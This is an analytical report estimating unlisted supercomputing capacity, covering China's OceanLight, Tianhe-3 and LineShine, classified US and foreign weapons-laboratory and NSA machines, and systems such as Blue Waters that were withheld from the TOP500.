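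| OceanLight | Estimate above | at least 1.5 | 1.0–1.2 | Largest published run |
| Tianhe-3 | The Next Platform, October 2021 | about 1.3 | over 1 | Anonymous source |
| Tianhe-3 | Kahaner, November 2021 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Conference talk |
| Tianhe-3 | Han and colleagues, 2026 | 1.6 | – | Users' description |
| Tianhe-3 | Estimate above | 1.3–1.6 | 0.9–1.3 | Users' description |
| Tianhe Xingyi | The Next Platform | 2.05 | 1.57 | Rumour |

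The widely quoted figures for OceanLight, 1.3 EF peak and 1.05 EF on HPL, have a single known origin. The Next Platform published them first, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* attributes them to one source in the United States with knowledge of developments in China. TechRadar's *China may be secretly sitting on the two most powerful supercomputers* repeated the story but mistakenly presented the theoretical peak of 1.3 EF as an HPL score.

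Kahaner gave the same two numbers in a talk a few weeks later, and DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* and FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* reported them. Kahaner may have had his own information, but a second source would be unlikely to give exactly the same figures. The numbers in several articles may therefore all come from one anonymous person.

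The peak of 1.3 EF is too low for the full machine, since the quantum simulation ran on processors with a combined peak of about 1.5 EF. The HPL run may have used only about 94,000 processors, or all 107,520 may have run at a lower clock rate, about 1.97 GHz, in March 2021. The HPL figure of 1.05 EF is plausible because it falls within the range estimated from the papers.

Tom's Hardware repeated a claim that one of the machines draws about 35 MW. If that machine is OceanLight, 1.05 EF at 35 MW is exactly 30 billion operations per second per watt, the minimum in Qian's specification. The engineers may have just met their target, or the source may have passed on planned values instead of measured ones.

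Kahaner's figures for Tianhe-3 are well above The Next Platform's, so they did not all come from one source. His peak of 1.7 EF may be out of date. *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the same peak for an earlier design, due in 2019, that paired Arm processors with separate Matrix accelerators, whereas the machine that Han and colleagues used has a single MT-3000 in each node. Someone may also have confused peak with HPL speed, because 1.3 EF is the peak in The Next Platform's account and the HPL speed in Kahaner's.

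The Next Platform reported the highest figures, 2.05 EF peak and 1.57 EF on HPL, as rumours about Xingyi, a machine at the national centre in Guangzhou. Most reports place Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, but TechPowerUp repeated the figures and treated Xingyi as another name for Tianhe-3. Counting them as two machines would add far more to China's national total than counting them as one. At 11.5 TF per processor, a peak of 2.05 EF would take about 178,000 processors, 60% more than the 110,000 that Han and colleagues give as Tianhe-3's minimum. No published run shows whether Xingyi is a second machine or an expanded Tianhe-3, or whether the rumour is wrong.

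### The rumoured third machine

Sugon's prototype for Shenzhen used x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, so the project depended on American licences. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* noted that the US government could end the project by cutting off the licensing. The processors were to come from Hygon, which made a version of an AMD chip under a joint venture with AMD. The United States put the joint venture's Chinese partner on the Entity List in 2019.

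At SC21, Kahaner said that a two-exaflop/s machine was planned for 2022 but would probably be delayed. Qian had said earlier in 2021 that Sugon would use a new version of the processor with a Hygon accelerator. Kahaner doubted that Sugon could make this change soon, according to DatacenterDynamics.

Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* later repeated a South China Morning Post claim that a third machine was running. It noted that, unlike OceanLight and Tianhe-3, this machine had no Gordon Bell entry. The evidence for it is therefore a newspaper report and an old plan, with no run from which to estimate its size.

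The Shenzhen centre's current exascale machine also counts against the claim. It is LineShine, which Dongarra describes as a CPU-only design on Arm processors whose hardware development started in 2023. Sugon's x86 machine would have been a different system. The centre seems to have dropped that plan, though nobody involved has said so publicly.

A smaller Hygon machine, ORISE, certainly exists. Han and colleagues ran their program on all 7,086 of its nodes, which have Hygon processors and four Hygon accelerators each, giving the machine a peak of 200 PF. They call it the most advanced GPU-based supercomputer in China. If that was right in April 2026, no Hygon exascale machine was in use by then, or at least none that they knew of or could mention.

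*TokaGLINT* (2026), a September paper on simulating fusion reactors, reports experiments on newer hardware, which it calls "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer". Each node has eight GPUs with a double-precision peak of 32.7 TF each, more than four times that of an ORISE accelerator. The GPUs run code written for HIP, AMD's programming system, which Hygon's accelerators also use. This suggests that Hygon made them, but the description of the hardware gives neither the manufacturer nor the number of nodes. An exaflop/s would take about 3,800 such nodes, roughly half as many as ORISE has, so a Hygon exascale machine is now technically feasible, though whether China has built one is unknown.

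### Limits of the method

The method gives a minimum because a paper shows only the processors one program used, which can be a small fraction of the machine. The flame paper of August 2025 describes a pilot system, abbreviated LS, with 256 nodes of two LX2 processors each. LineShine uses the same processors, and at the speeds Dongarra gives, 256 nodes have a peak of 31 PF. The full LineShine, which entered the TOP500 ten months later, is almost 90 times as fast. An analyst who found the pilot in 2025 would have learned of a new Chinese processor, but not that an exascale machine was coming.

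Mistaking a run for a machine can also cause overcounting, by adding a supercomputer that does not exist. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) describes a run on up to 19.2 million OceanLight cores. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* reported this as a new system with 49,230 nodes. That figure is 19.2 million divided by 390, the total number of cores in each processor, but the paper counts only the 384 compute cores, so the run used about 50,000 nodes. This was most likely a little under half of OceanLight. Anyone who added the reported system to OceanLight would have counted the same processors twice.

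Errors in node counts also spread. The Next Platform's article on OceanLight gives the number of processors as both 107,520 and 107,250, evidently because of a typing error. Lockwood lists both figures and a third, 107,136. The flame paper gives 102,400. These counts differ by at most 5%, but other discrepancies are much larger. According to *PWDFT-SW* (2024), a program called UniQ scaled to 399,360 nodes of OceanLight, which would imply a peak of 5.5 EF. But 399,360 is exactly 1,024 × 390, so it is almost certainly the number of cores in 1,024 nodes.

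Speeds are less reliable than processor counts because they depend on the program and the number format, and none of the speeds below is comparable to an HPL score. Liu and colleagues reported 1.2 EF for their largest quantum circuit in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 EF in mixed 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On the same machine, the 32-bit simulation of Sycamore's circuit reached only 60 PF because the processors spent most of their time waiting for data. The turbine simulation of 2023 reached 115.8 PF in double precision, according to the *SC23 Proceedings* (2023).

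Theoretical speeds also depend on the number format. A machine called Tecorigin, which Han and colleagues also used, has a peak of 1.31 EF with only 512 nodes, but that figure is for FP16. If the format is left out, Tecorigin looks like a third exascale machine. Han and colleagues also give ORISE's measured speed of 80 PF as 40% of its double-precision peak, although the program ran in a mix of 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

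The number of processors is useful even when a team reports no speed. In 2022, researchers simulated quantum systems on 40 million OceanLight cores. They did not say how fast the program ran, as insideHPC's *Exascale in China?* (2022) noted, but that many cores correspond to more than 102,000 processors.

The method fails for a machine whose users do not publish. Prize committees and journals reward university teams for describing the computers they use, but companies and weapons laboratories have no such incentive. According to Tom's Hardware, Kahaner's slides mentioned several Chinese systems of 100 to 500 PF, some with domestic chips and others with commercially available AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware. The three anonymous machines at the top of the domestic list fall in or near that range. Unless their users publish papers that describe the hardware, outsiders cannot match them to a site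 or an owner, or check whether they are parts of a machine already counted.

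## LineShine, an unlisted machine that was submitted in 2026

Estimates of LineShine's speed can be checked against an HPL result, unlike those for OceanLight and Tianhe-3. The machine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, was unlisted until 23 June 2026, when it entered the TOP500 in first place. Researchers and journalists had already published a good deal about it, and an estimate made in May from their figures would have been about 10% too low for peak speed and 9–27% too low for HPL speed.

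### What outsiders could work out by May 2026

LineShine's processor, the LX2, appeared in print before the machine did. The flame paper of August 2025 described a pilot system called LS, and *Matrix-PIC* (January 2026), a paper on simulating charged particles, also used an LS pilot. *Matrix-PIC* lists each LX2 as having "over 256 cores" and a clock rate of at least 1.3 GHz. The actual figures are 304 cores and 1.55 GHz, so the vagueness looks deliberate.

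Even these figures give a minimum speed. Each core has a matrix unit that multiplies every number in one list of eight by every number in another, and adds the 64 products to 64 running totals. That makes 128 operations. If a core does this once per clock cycle, the processor's peak is at least

256 cores × 128 operations × 1.3 GHz ≈ 42.6 TF

The January figures give 71% of the actual peak, which is 60.3 TF. They don't indicate how many processors the full machine would have.

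The Shenzhen centre unveiled LineShine in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026). Its users then became much more precise. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper from the same month, lists 20,480 nodes as "the full machine", with two LX2 processors in each and 60.3 TF per processor:

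20,480 × 2 × 60.3 TF ≈ 2.47 EF

If LineShine matched the 65–81% efficiency of other large machines, that peak would give an Rmax of 1.6 to 2.0 EF. The centre's target was 2 EF, as PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors* reported in late April and Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* reported in May. If that target referred to HPL speed, 20,480 nodes would have just met it, and only at the top of the efficiency range.

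A lower figure, 1.54 EF, also circulated in May. TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) gave it as the system's performance, while TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* described it as AI training performance. It was therefore probably the speed of one program, and treating it as the machine's speed would put LineShine 30% below its later HPL score. Both sites also gave the number of cores as about 2.45 million. LineShine has 40,960 processors with 304 cores each, or 12.45 million cores, so the published number must be missing its first digit.

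Reports of the machine's second phase could have led to a larger mistake. PC Gamer wrote that the centre would add 47,000 processors, which on top of the 40,960 already reported would have brought the peak to 5.3 EF. According to hpc.ipb.ac.rs, 47,000 was roughly the total after the expansion, which ran from April to mid-June. The TOP500 entry supports this, since it implies 45,360 processors.

### What the submission showed

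The table compares the earlier figures with those in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and the machine's list entry.

| | Public by May 2026 | Submitted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 20,480 | 22,680 (from the core count) |
| Rpeak | 2.47 EF (calculated) | 2.736 EF |
| Rmax | 2 EF (target) | 2.198 EF |
| HPL-MxP | – | 7.92 EF |
| HPCG | – | 22.00 PF |
| Power | – | 42.2 MW |

The error in the estimated peak came entirely from the number of nodes. The estimated speed per processor was right, because 13,789,440 cores doing 128 operations per cycle at 1.55 GHz give exactly the submitted Rpeak. LineShine was also unusually efficient on HPL, reaching 80% of peak. Applying TaihuLight's 74% to the estimated peak would have predicted 1.83 EF, 17% below the result.

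The TOP500 entry allows some further checks. It gives the problem size as n = 37,647,359, which takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, or four and a half hours at the measured speed. The Singapore machine needed about 22 minutes. The table of coefficients fills 11.3 petabytes, so with 64 GB of fast memory and 512 GB of ordinary memory per node, it would need at least about 18,000 nodes. The power figure is also plausible. Dongarra puts the peak draw of each processor at 690 W, so 45,360 of them would use about 31 MW, leaving 11 MW for everything else.

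These checks show that the submitted figures agree with each other and with the hardware documentation. They would not catch false figures that were consistent, but Dongarra has also seen the machine, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. The power figure is the least certain because the owners measured it at level 1, the least demanding of the list's three measurement levels.

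### The design and its speed in low precision

LineShine has no GPUs, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in most of the fastest supercomputers. Those machines lose time moving data between their GPUs and ordinary processors. According to Dongarra, LineShine's designers instead put matrix units inside the ordinary cores, next to vector units that handle the less regular work. Each LX2 processor has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package, which delivers about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 GB of slower memory outside it. A cabinet holds 256 nodes and has a peak of 30.9 PF.

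Dongarra gives these theoretical peaks:

| Format | Per node | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 120.6 TF | 2.7 EF |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 241.2 TF | 5.4 EF |
| FP16 | 482.4 TF | 11 EF |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 1,920 trillion operations/s | 40.2 EF |

The last total is slightly off. With 22,680 nodes it should be 43.5 EF.

LineShine ran HPL-MxP only 3.6 times as fast as HPL because its FP16 peak is only four times its FP64 peak. It reached 72% of the FP16 peak, which left little room for a larger gain. El Capitan, which uses accelerators, ran HPL-MxP 9.2 times as fast as HPL.

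An Nvidia H100 has an FP16 peak of about 1 PF, so a machine's FP16 speed in petaflop/s is roughly its capacity in what analysts call H100-equivalents. LineShine's 11 EF comes to about 11,000. Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. LineShine, the fastest listed supercomputer in the world, therefore has between 5% and 6% of the AI capacity that one company was running fifteen months earlier. It takes four LX2 processors to match one H100, and each draws about as much power as an H100.

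These are theoretical peaks, but no plausible difference in efficiency would close an eighteenfold gap. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the large cloud companies submitted their systems. LineShine is also small next to China's own AI capacity. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reported that an industry ministry official put the national total at 2,592 EF at the end of September 2026. If the ministry counts in FP16, LineShine supplies 0.4% of that.

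### Why the node counts conflict

Publications give three different sizes for LineShine.

| Nodes | Peak (EF) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 2.47 | Users' paper of April 2026, repeated in the press |
| 22,680 | 2.74 | TOP500 core count divided by 608 cores per node |
| 23,552 | 2.84 | 92 cabinets of 256 nodes |

The lowest node count given for LineShine, 20,480, still appeared after the machine was listed. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gave it alongside a total of 13,789,440 cores, although 20,480 nodes with 608 cores each have only 12.45 million. In September, *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulator, gave 22,680 nodes, while *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) still gave only "over 20,000" and a peak of over 2.5 EF. Dongarra's report uses 22,680 nodes but gives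 a total of 13,698,720 cores, which is exactly 22,680 × 604, so somebody probably multiplied by 604 instead of 608.

The three numbers most likely describe different things. The 20,480 nodes may have been the whole machine before the second phase, or the largest block that scientists could use at once. Dongarra describes a drug-screening run on that many. The HPL run used 22,680 nodes, which would fill 88.6 cabinets, so the owners must have left part of at least one cabinet out. Some nodes may have been faulty. The operators may also have chosen a number that suits HPL, which spreads its table over a rectangular grid and runs best when the grid is nearly square; 22,680 is 140 × 162. Ninety-two full cabinets would hold 23,552 nodes, and nobody has published a result from all of them.

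A checker could be confident that LineShine has at least 22,680 nodes, because its core count, peak speed and power all fit that number. The installed machine may be 4% larger, with another 872 nodes. At the same efficiency, those nodes would reach about 84 PF on HPL, enough to rank in the world's top 50 on their own. A 15% gap between two figures could therefore arise because one covers the nodes in a benchmark run and the other covers all the nodes installed, and it would be worth ruling that out before treating the gap as a false declaration.

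### What stayed undisclosed

The submission left out the LX2 processor's designer, factory and manufacturing process. The TOP500 entry lists the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as the manufacturer, but that company built the system, not the processor. Dongarra writes that the "exact processor model, fabrication process, and manufacturer are not stated".

The usual guess is that Huawei designed the processor. Tom's Hardware traces this guess to Jon Peddie Research and adds that the pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. The work in the April paper also used KML, Huawei's mathematical library for Kunpeng chips. KML would be a natural choice for a Huawei processor, but it might also run on another designer's Arm chip. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the processor with its 7-nanometre-class process, because export controls rule out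 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the most advanced lithography machines. No documentation confirms either guess.

The origin of the memory matters too, because HBM is hard to make. Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026), citing the state broadcaster, reports that LineShine has China's first domestically developed HBM, but does not name a producer.

The entry does show the minimum that LineShine's suppliers must have produced. Each LX2 contains two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the cores, and eight stacks of HBM, so the 45,360 processors in the HPL run required 90,720 working dies and 362,880 memory stacks. These totals exclude spares, rejects and any nodes not used in the run.

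### Why the centre submitted it

ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* calls LineShine the first non-Lenovo Chinese system in "quite some time".

Tom's Hardware points to the domestic parts as a reason for the submission. If LineShine depends on no Western component, Washington cannot cut off its supply. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst quoted by Global Times in June, likewise linked the earlier restraint to sanctions and the new openness to China's technical progress. *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking* (Liu, 2026) quotes a statement in which the centre presented the machine as a success "in overcoming foreign technology restrictions". But OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also run on Chinese processors, and nobody submitted them.

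Addison Snell, head of the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters that he attributed the submission to a wish for recognition. The submission surprised him, but the speed did not. Goodrich saw it as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls do not work. Both were interpreting the motive from outside. The centre's behaviour fits their interpretations, since teams using LineShine also entered 14 papers for Gordon Bell prizes, according to Dongarra. But OceanLight's users won the same prize in 2021 without anyone submitting that machine to the TOP500.

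The reported lack of public funding is the only explanation that separates LineShine from the earlier machines. The claim is hearsay from one visitor, Dongarra, who was told about it, according to The Next Web, and nobody has published the project's accounts. It is also surprising, because LineShine is in a national supercomputing centre and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). The claim may mean only that no national research programme paid for the hardware, in which case the money could have come from the city, a public company or a supplier.

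### The list five months later

If China had dropped its restrictions altogether, other large machines should have followed LineShine onto the list. None had by November 2026, when TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". This favours an explanation specific to LineShine, though five months may be too short for a change of policy to show.

Press coverage identified only one new Chinese entry, from CTyun, the cloud business of the state-owned China Telecom. Its performance must be at least 2.857 PF, the entry threshold, and below the 342.6 PF of Hanggang, a South Korean machine that Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) names as the fastest newcomer. Given the organisers' remark, it is probably much closer to the threshold.

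China's domestic ranking also remained incomplete. LineShine topped the 2026 edition at 4.5 times the speed of the 2025 leader, according to Global Times. That puts the 2025 leader at about 488 PF, the same speed as the anonymous machine that led in 2024. The 2025 edition therefore still left out OceanLight, which is at least twice as fast.

Another large machine was already visible in the same April paper that gave LineShine's size. Its authors also ran their program on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which they call exascale. It has 5,632 nodes, each with two processors and eight accelerators. They do not name the chips, but "64-bit CISC-based" processors would normally be x86 chips, which in a Chinese machine suggests Hygon. The fusion paper of September 2026 describes nodes with eight accelerators of 32.7 TF each. If CNIS uses the same ones, its double-precision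 peak is

5,632 × 8 × 32.7 TF ≈ 1.47 EF

If so, China had the Hygon exascale machine only hinted at in the fusion paper. The match is uncertain because "exascale" may refer to a lower-precision speed, and because Han and colleagues, writing in the same month, still called the much smaller ORISE China's most advanced GPU-based supercomputer.

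## Classified machines in weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies

The United States also uses supercomputers for secret work, but its nuclear weapons laboratories submit their largest machines to the TOP500. El Capitan, which runs weapons simulations on a classified network, supplied 9% of the total performance of the November 2026 list. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, keeps the size of its machines secret as well as their use, so outsiders have to rely on old list entries, contracts and press reports.

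### How Livermore benchmarks a machine before it moves

Livermore could easily publish El Capitan's speed because the machine spent its first months on an unclassified network. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the manufacturer, HPE, delivered the compute blades between March and May 2024. Administrators got access in June, followed by the first users. HPE ran benchmarks and applications on site, and the laboratory accepted the machine in October. Users ran jobs on the unclassified network until mid-March 2025, when the laboratory moved the machine to the classified one.

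The acceptance benchmarks included programs for cosmology, molecular dynamics, neural networks and climate, but not HPL. LeGendre and Bertsch give no results for them. The laboratory submitted an HPL score of 1.742 EF, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online* (2025). HPL generates its own equations, so a score shows the hardware's speed without disclosing anything about weapons.

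The laboratory also had to demonstrate at least three unclassified applications from the weapons programme. One of them, Ares, simulated the mixing of two fluids on 2,048 nodes and did four times as much work as on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship. Another, Miranda, ran a wind-tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes.

These runs allow a test of the method that gave OceanLight's minimum speed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists a small sibling of El Capitan, RZAdams, with 128 nodes and a peak of 32.1 PF, or about 251 TF per node. If Livermore had never submitted El Capitan, an analyst could have worked out from the Miranda run that

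Rpeak ≥ 4,096 × 251 TF ≈ 1.03 EF

The actual peak is 2.82 EF, so the minimum would have been 36% of it. OceanLight's users probably came much closer to using their whole machine, because they were competing for a prize that rewards scale.

El Capitan's TOP500 entry was updated after the machine moved to the classified network. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), published eight months after the move, lists a new measurement of 1.809 EF, 4% above the old one, but does not give the date of the run. The laboratory may have run HPL on the classified network and released the score, or it may have submitted an older run. At that speed, a run with the listed problem size of n = 24,768,000 takes about 93 minutes, so repeating it would take little time away from classified work.

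Livermore's Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine, moved to classified work in April 2013 after a period of open science runs (Johnston 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions*).

### Weapons-laboratory machines on the list

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are the three laboratories that design and maintain the American nuclear arsenal. Livermore had 14 machines on the June 2025 list, more than any other site, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*. The table shows the laboratories' most prominent machines and some smaller ones. The ranks come from different editions of the list, and their sources include June 2026 data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), an HPE release (2025) and Wikiwand's *List of the top supercomputers in the United States*, which copies Wikipedia.

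| Machine | Laboratory | Rmax (PF) | Rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 1,809 | 2nd, November 2026 | TOP500 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | 208.1 | 14th, June 2026 | Meuer and colleagues |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 98.5 | 19th, June 2025 | Wikiwand |
| Sierra | Livermore | 94.6 | 23rd, November 2025 | TOP500, Wikiwand |
| El Dorado | Sandia | 68.0 | 28th, June 2025 | Wikiwand |
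| HPE Cray EX, processors only | Los Alamos and Sandia | 30.0 | 57th, June 2025 | TOP500 |
| RZAdams | Livermore | – | 72nd, November 2025 | HPE |
| Dell cluster | Sandia | 8.4 | 216th, June 2026 | TOP500 |
| Dell cluster | Livermore | 5.7 | 297th, November 2026 | TOP500 |

Some of these machines do no classified work. Tuolumne, a tenth of El Capitan's size, and RZAdams are both on Livermore's unclassified network. The list does not record which network a machine is on, so readers cannot use it to separate American weapons computing from the rest.

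Being on the classified network does not seem to keep a machine off the list. In 2022 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had three small test machines for El Capitan. The laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems* lists Tioga on its open network, rzVernal on a restricted one and Tenaya on the classified one. Thomas (2022) reported in *El Capitan testbed systems rank among top 200* that all three were in the top 200 that June. The laboratory may have benchmarked Tenaya before connecting it to the classified network, as it did with El Capitan.

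The weapons laboratories may not list every machine, but they do list their flagships. A secret machine much larger than El Capitan would have needed its own money, power and building while the same agency was publicly paying for El Capitan. The American total on the TOP500 therefore probably includes most of the laboratories' capacity.

### Anonymous government entries

The NSA used to be on the list under its own name. TOP500's *National Security Agency* shows the agency in fourth place in June 1993, with a CM-5 made by Thinking Machines. Its last entry, in June 1998, ranked 491st.

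Other entries listed the owner only as "Government". In June 1995 a Cray T3D owned by an unnamed American government body ranked fourth, while the highest-ranked machine under the NSA's name was 20th. The T3D may have belonged to another agency, or the NSA may have put its name on only some of its machines.

By November 1998 anonymous machines held second and third place on the TOP500. parallel.ru's copy of that list has ten of them in the top 165, all in the United States and all with "Classified" as their field of use. Their combined speed was 2.56 teraflops, almost twice that of the leading machine, Sandia's ASCI Red. Any US total calculated from the list would therefore have included a good deal of classified computing whose owners were not named.

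| Entry | Machine | Rmax | Rank when first or highest | Later rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Cray T3D | 100.5 GF | 4th, June 1995 | 58th, November 1998 |
| Government | Cray T3E1200, 1,084 cores | 892 GF | 2nd, November 1998 | 10th, November 2000 |
| Government | Cray T3E1200, 1,900 cores | 1,166 GF | 11th, June 2001 | 500th, June 2005 |
| Government Classified | HP cluster | 67.1 TF | 152nd, June 2011 | 423rd, June 2012 |
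| Government | HP cluster | 182.5 TF | 187th, June 2013 | 435th, June 2015 |

(A gigaflop/s, GF, is a thousandth of a TF.) The two T3E1200s were probably the same machine before and after an expansion. They have the same type of processor, and the larger one appeared on the first list that no longer included the smaller one.

Anonymous entries became more common around 2000. Daukantas (2000), in *Energy holds supercomputing high ground*, counted 22 classified machines, none with a named agency, among the 75 American federal systems in June 2000. Two of the 22 were in the top ten, according to Route Fifty's *U.S. government owns seven of the 10 fastest computers* (2000). A year later, 30 of 85 federal systems were classified, according to Route Fifty's *85 U.S. federal supercomputers among world's top 500* (2001).

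The practice lasted until at least June 2015, but the machines became much less important. TOP500's *Government Classified* covers entries from November 2005 to June 2012, and none ranked above 81st. They were ordinary HP clusters, some with Ethernet, like many of the commercial machines on the list at the time. The largest intelligence machines had probably stopped appearing by then.

Nobody has explained why the owners allowed these entries, but an anonymous entry would have given Cray or HP credit for a sale without naming the customer.

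The TOP500 may have listed only part of the NSA's equipment even in the years when it named the agency. *NSA and CSS Computer Resources* (1994), an outsider's tally posted to a mailing list, lists three Cray C916 machines at the agency's Fort Meade headquarters, but the agency's TOP500 page shows one. Nobody has verified the tally, and the TOP500 page may combine identical machines.

The tally also includes a machine, SMPP-2/2M, apparently due in late 1996 and rated at almost 40 times all the others combined. Its name and rating suggest special-purpose hardware. Codebreaking relies mainly on operations on whole numbers and individual bits, which HPL does not measure, and the TOP500's rules exclude machines that are not general-purpose. An agency could therefore have enormous codebreaking capacity without having a machine that qualified for the list.

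### What is known about the NSA's computing today

The best recent evidence is a ten-year, $2 billion contract between HPE and the National Security Agency, which HPE announced in September 2021 in *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins $2B GreenLake contract with the National Security Agency* (2021). HPE builds and manages the high-performance computing equipment, and the agency pays to use it. The equipment is in a data centre run by QTS and was due to start work in 2022. It consists of HPE's Apollo systems and ProLiant servers, according to Computer Weekly (2021), and the agency wanted it partly for AI.

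The $2 billion is probably the contract's maximum value. Washington Technology's *HPE touts $2B NSA high-performance computing contract* (2021) describes a "potential" ten-year, $2 billion deal, and agencies often spend less than the maximum.

The arrangement also makes the machines harder to count. HPE manages the equipment and QTS runs the building, so a survey of the NSA's own sites would miss them. QTS rents space to many customers, so the building's total power supply would not show how much the NSA uses.

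Budgets and buildings reveal even less about these machines. The government publishes budget totals for its intelligence programmes but no figure for the NSA's computers. In 2012 the journalist James Bamford reported in Wired that the agency was developing faster codebreaking machines at a classified computing facility in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. His report is evidence that the facility exists, but a building's size or cost does not show what hardware is inside, and anything installed in 2012 would now be obsolete.

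### What money and power can show

The price of El Capitan allows a rough upper bound for the HPE contract. El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Live Science. If the NSA spent the full $2 billion on hardware at the same price per exaflop/s, all of it in use at the same time, it would have

($2,000 million / $600 million) × 1.809 EF ≈ 6.0 EF

That would be about 31% of the November 2026 list, but it rests on extreme assumptions. Part of the money must pay for staff, storage, software, electricity and space. A ten-year service would probably also replace its hardware at least once. If half the money went to hardware and the NSA bought it in two equal rounds, each round would cost $500 million and provide about 1.5 EF.

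The 1.5 EF is an illustration, since nothing in the contract supports the 50% share or the two rounds. Prices could push the result either way, because hardware bought in 2022 would have been slower for the money than El Capitan, and hardware bought in 2027 will probably be faster. Apollo and ProLiant equipment comes with or without accelerators, which greatly affects its speed. If much of the money went to storage and data processing, the HPL speed could be close to zero.

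Therefore, 6 EF is a reasonable upper limit for this contract at 2024 prices, but there is no useful lower limit. The NSA's total could be higher, since it may have other contracts and its own machines.

A power figure would be a better starting point, because it limits what can run at one time. El Capitan reaches about 61 PF per megawatt on HPL. The Los Alamos and Sandia machine in the table above, which has no accelerators, reaches 30.0 PF with 6.28 MW, or 4.8 PF per megawatt. If an analyst knew that a secret site supplied 30 MW to its computers, then

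4.8 × 30 ≈ 140 PF, and 61 × 30 ≈ 1,830 PF

The site could have anything from 0.14 to 1.8 EF, or almost nothing if it used the power for storage. Knowing the type of processor could narrow this range a great deal. For the NSA's equipment at QTS, neither the power nor the processor is public, so the only available bound is the one based on money.

### Weapons laboratories in other countries

Britain has disclosed its weapons computers in much the same way as the United States. The Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston ranked 119th in November 1998 and 31st in June 2006, both times under its own name. In 2019 it chose a Cray machine called Vulcan with an expected speed of more than 7 PF (Alsop, 2019, *Supercomputer goes atomic*). Even at 65% efficiency, a machine with a peak of 7 PF would reach 4.6 PF on HPL, enough for the November 2026 list. Vulcan's rough size can therefore be estimated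 from the announcement, whether or not anyone submitted the machine to the TOP500.

France's Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), which does both civilian and military nuclear research, had machines in 33rd and 66th place on the November 1998 TOP500 list. The slower one was at Limeil, a weapons research site, but the list gave its field of use only as research. These entries are too old to indicate France's capacity today.

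The Chinese weapons work that outsiders know about may have run on machines already on the list. When it blacklisted the builder of Tianhe-2A in 2015, the US Commerce Department believed that the machine, then the fastest on the list, had been used for such work. If the Department was right, adding a separate allowance for weapons computing to China's total could count the same machines twice. The flagships that China later kept off the list may also do weapons work, but their absence is not evidence of it, since China withheld large machines generally.

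Any secret machines at China's weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, or at Russia's weapons laboratories in Sarov and Snezhinsk would add to the total. Estimating how much would require at least a reliable price, power draw or processor count for a machine at one of these sites.

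## Blue Waters and the company AI clusters, machines kept off the list by choice

Some large supercomputers are missing from the TOP500 because their owners chose not to submit them, not because they are secret. In 2012 the University of Illinois ran HPL on Blue Waters, a publicly funded supercomputer, but did not publish the score. Most companies with large AI clusters don't submit them either. Microsoft did submit one, Eagle, and its score can be used to roughly estimate the others. At Eagle's speed per chip, xAI's Colossus would reach about 7.8 EF, over three times as much as LineShine.

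### Why Blue Waters stayed off

Cray built Blue Waters for the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, with money from the US National Science Foundation and the state of Illinois. The machine was running in time for the November 2012 list, and insideHPC's *New TOP500 List is Full of Surprises* (2012) counted its absence as one of the surprises. Trader's *Blue Waters Opts Out of TOP500* (2012) reports that no open science system had opted out before.

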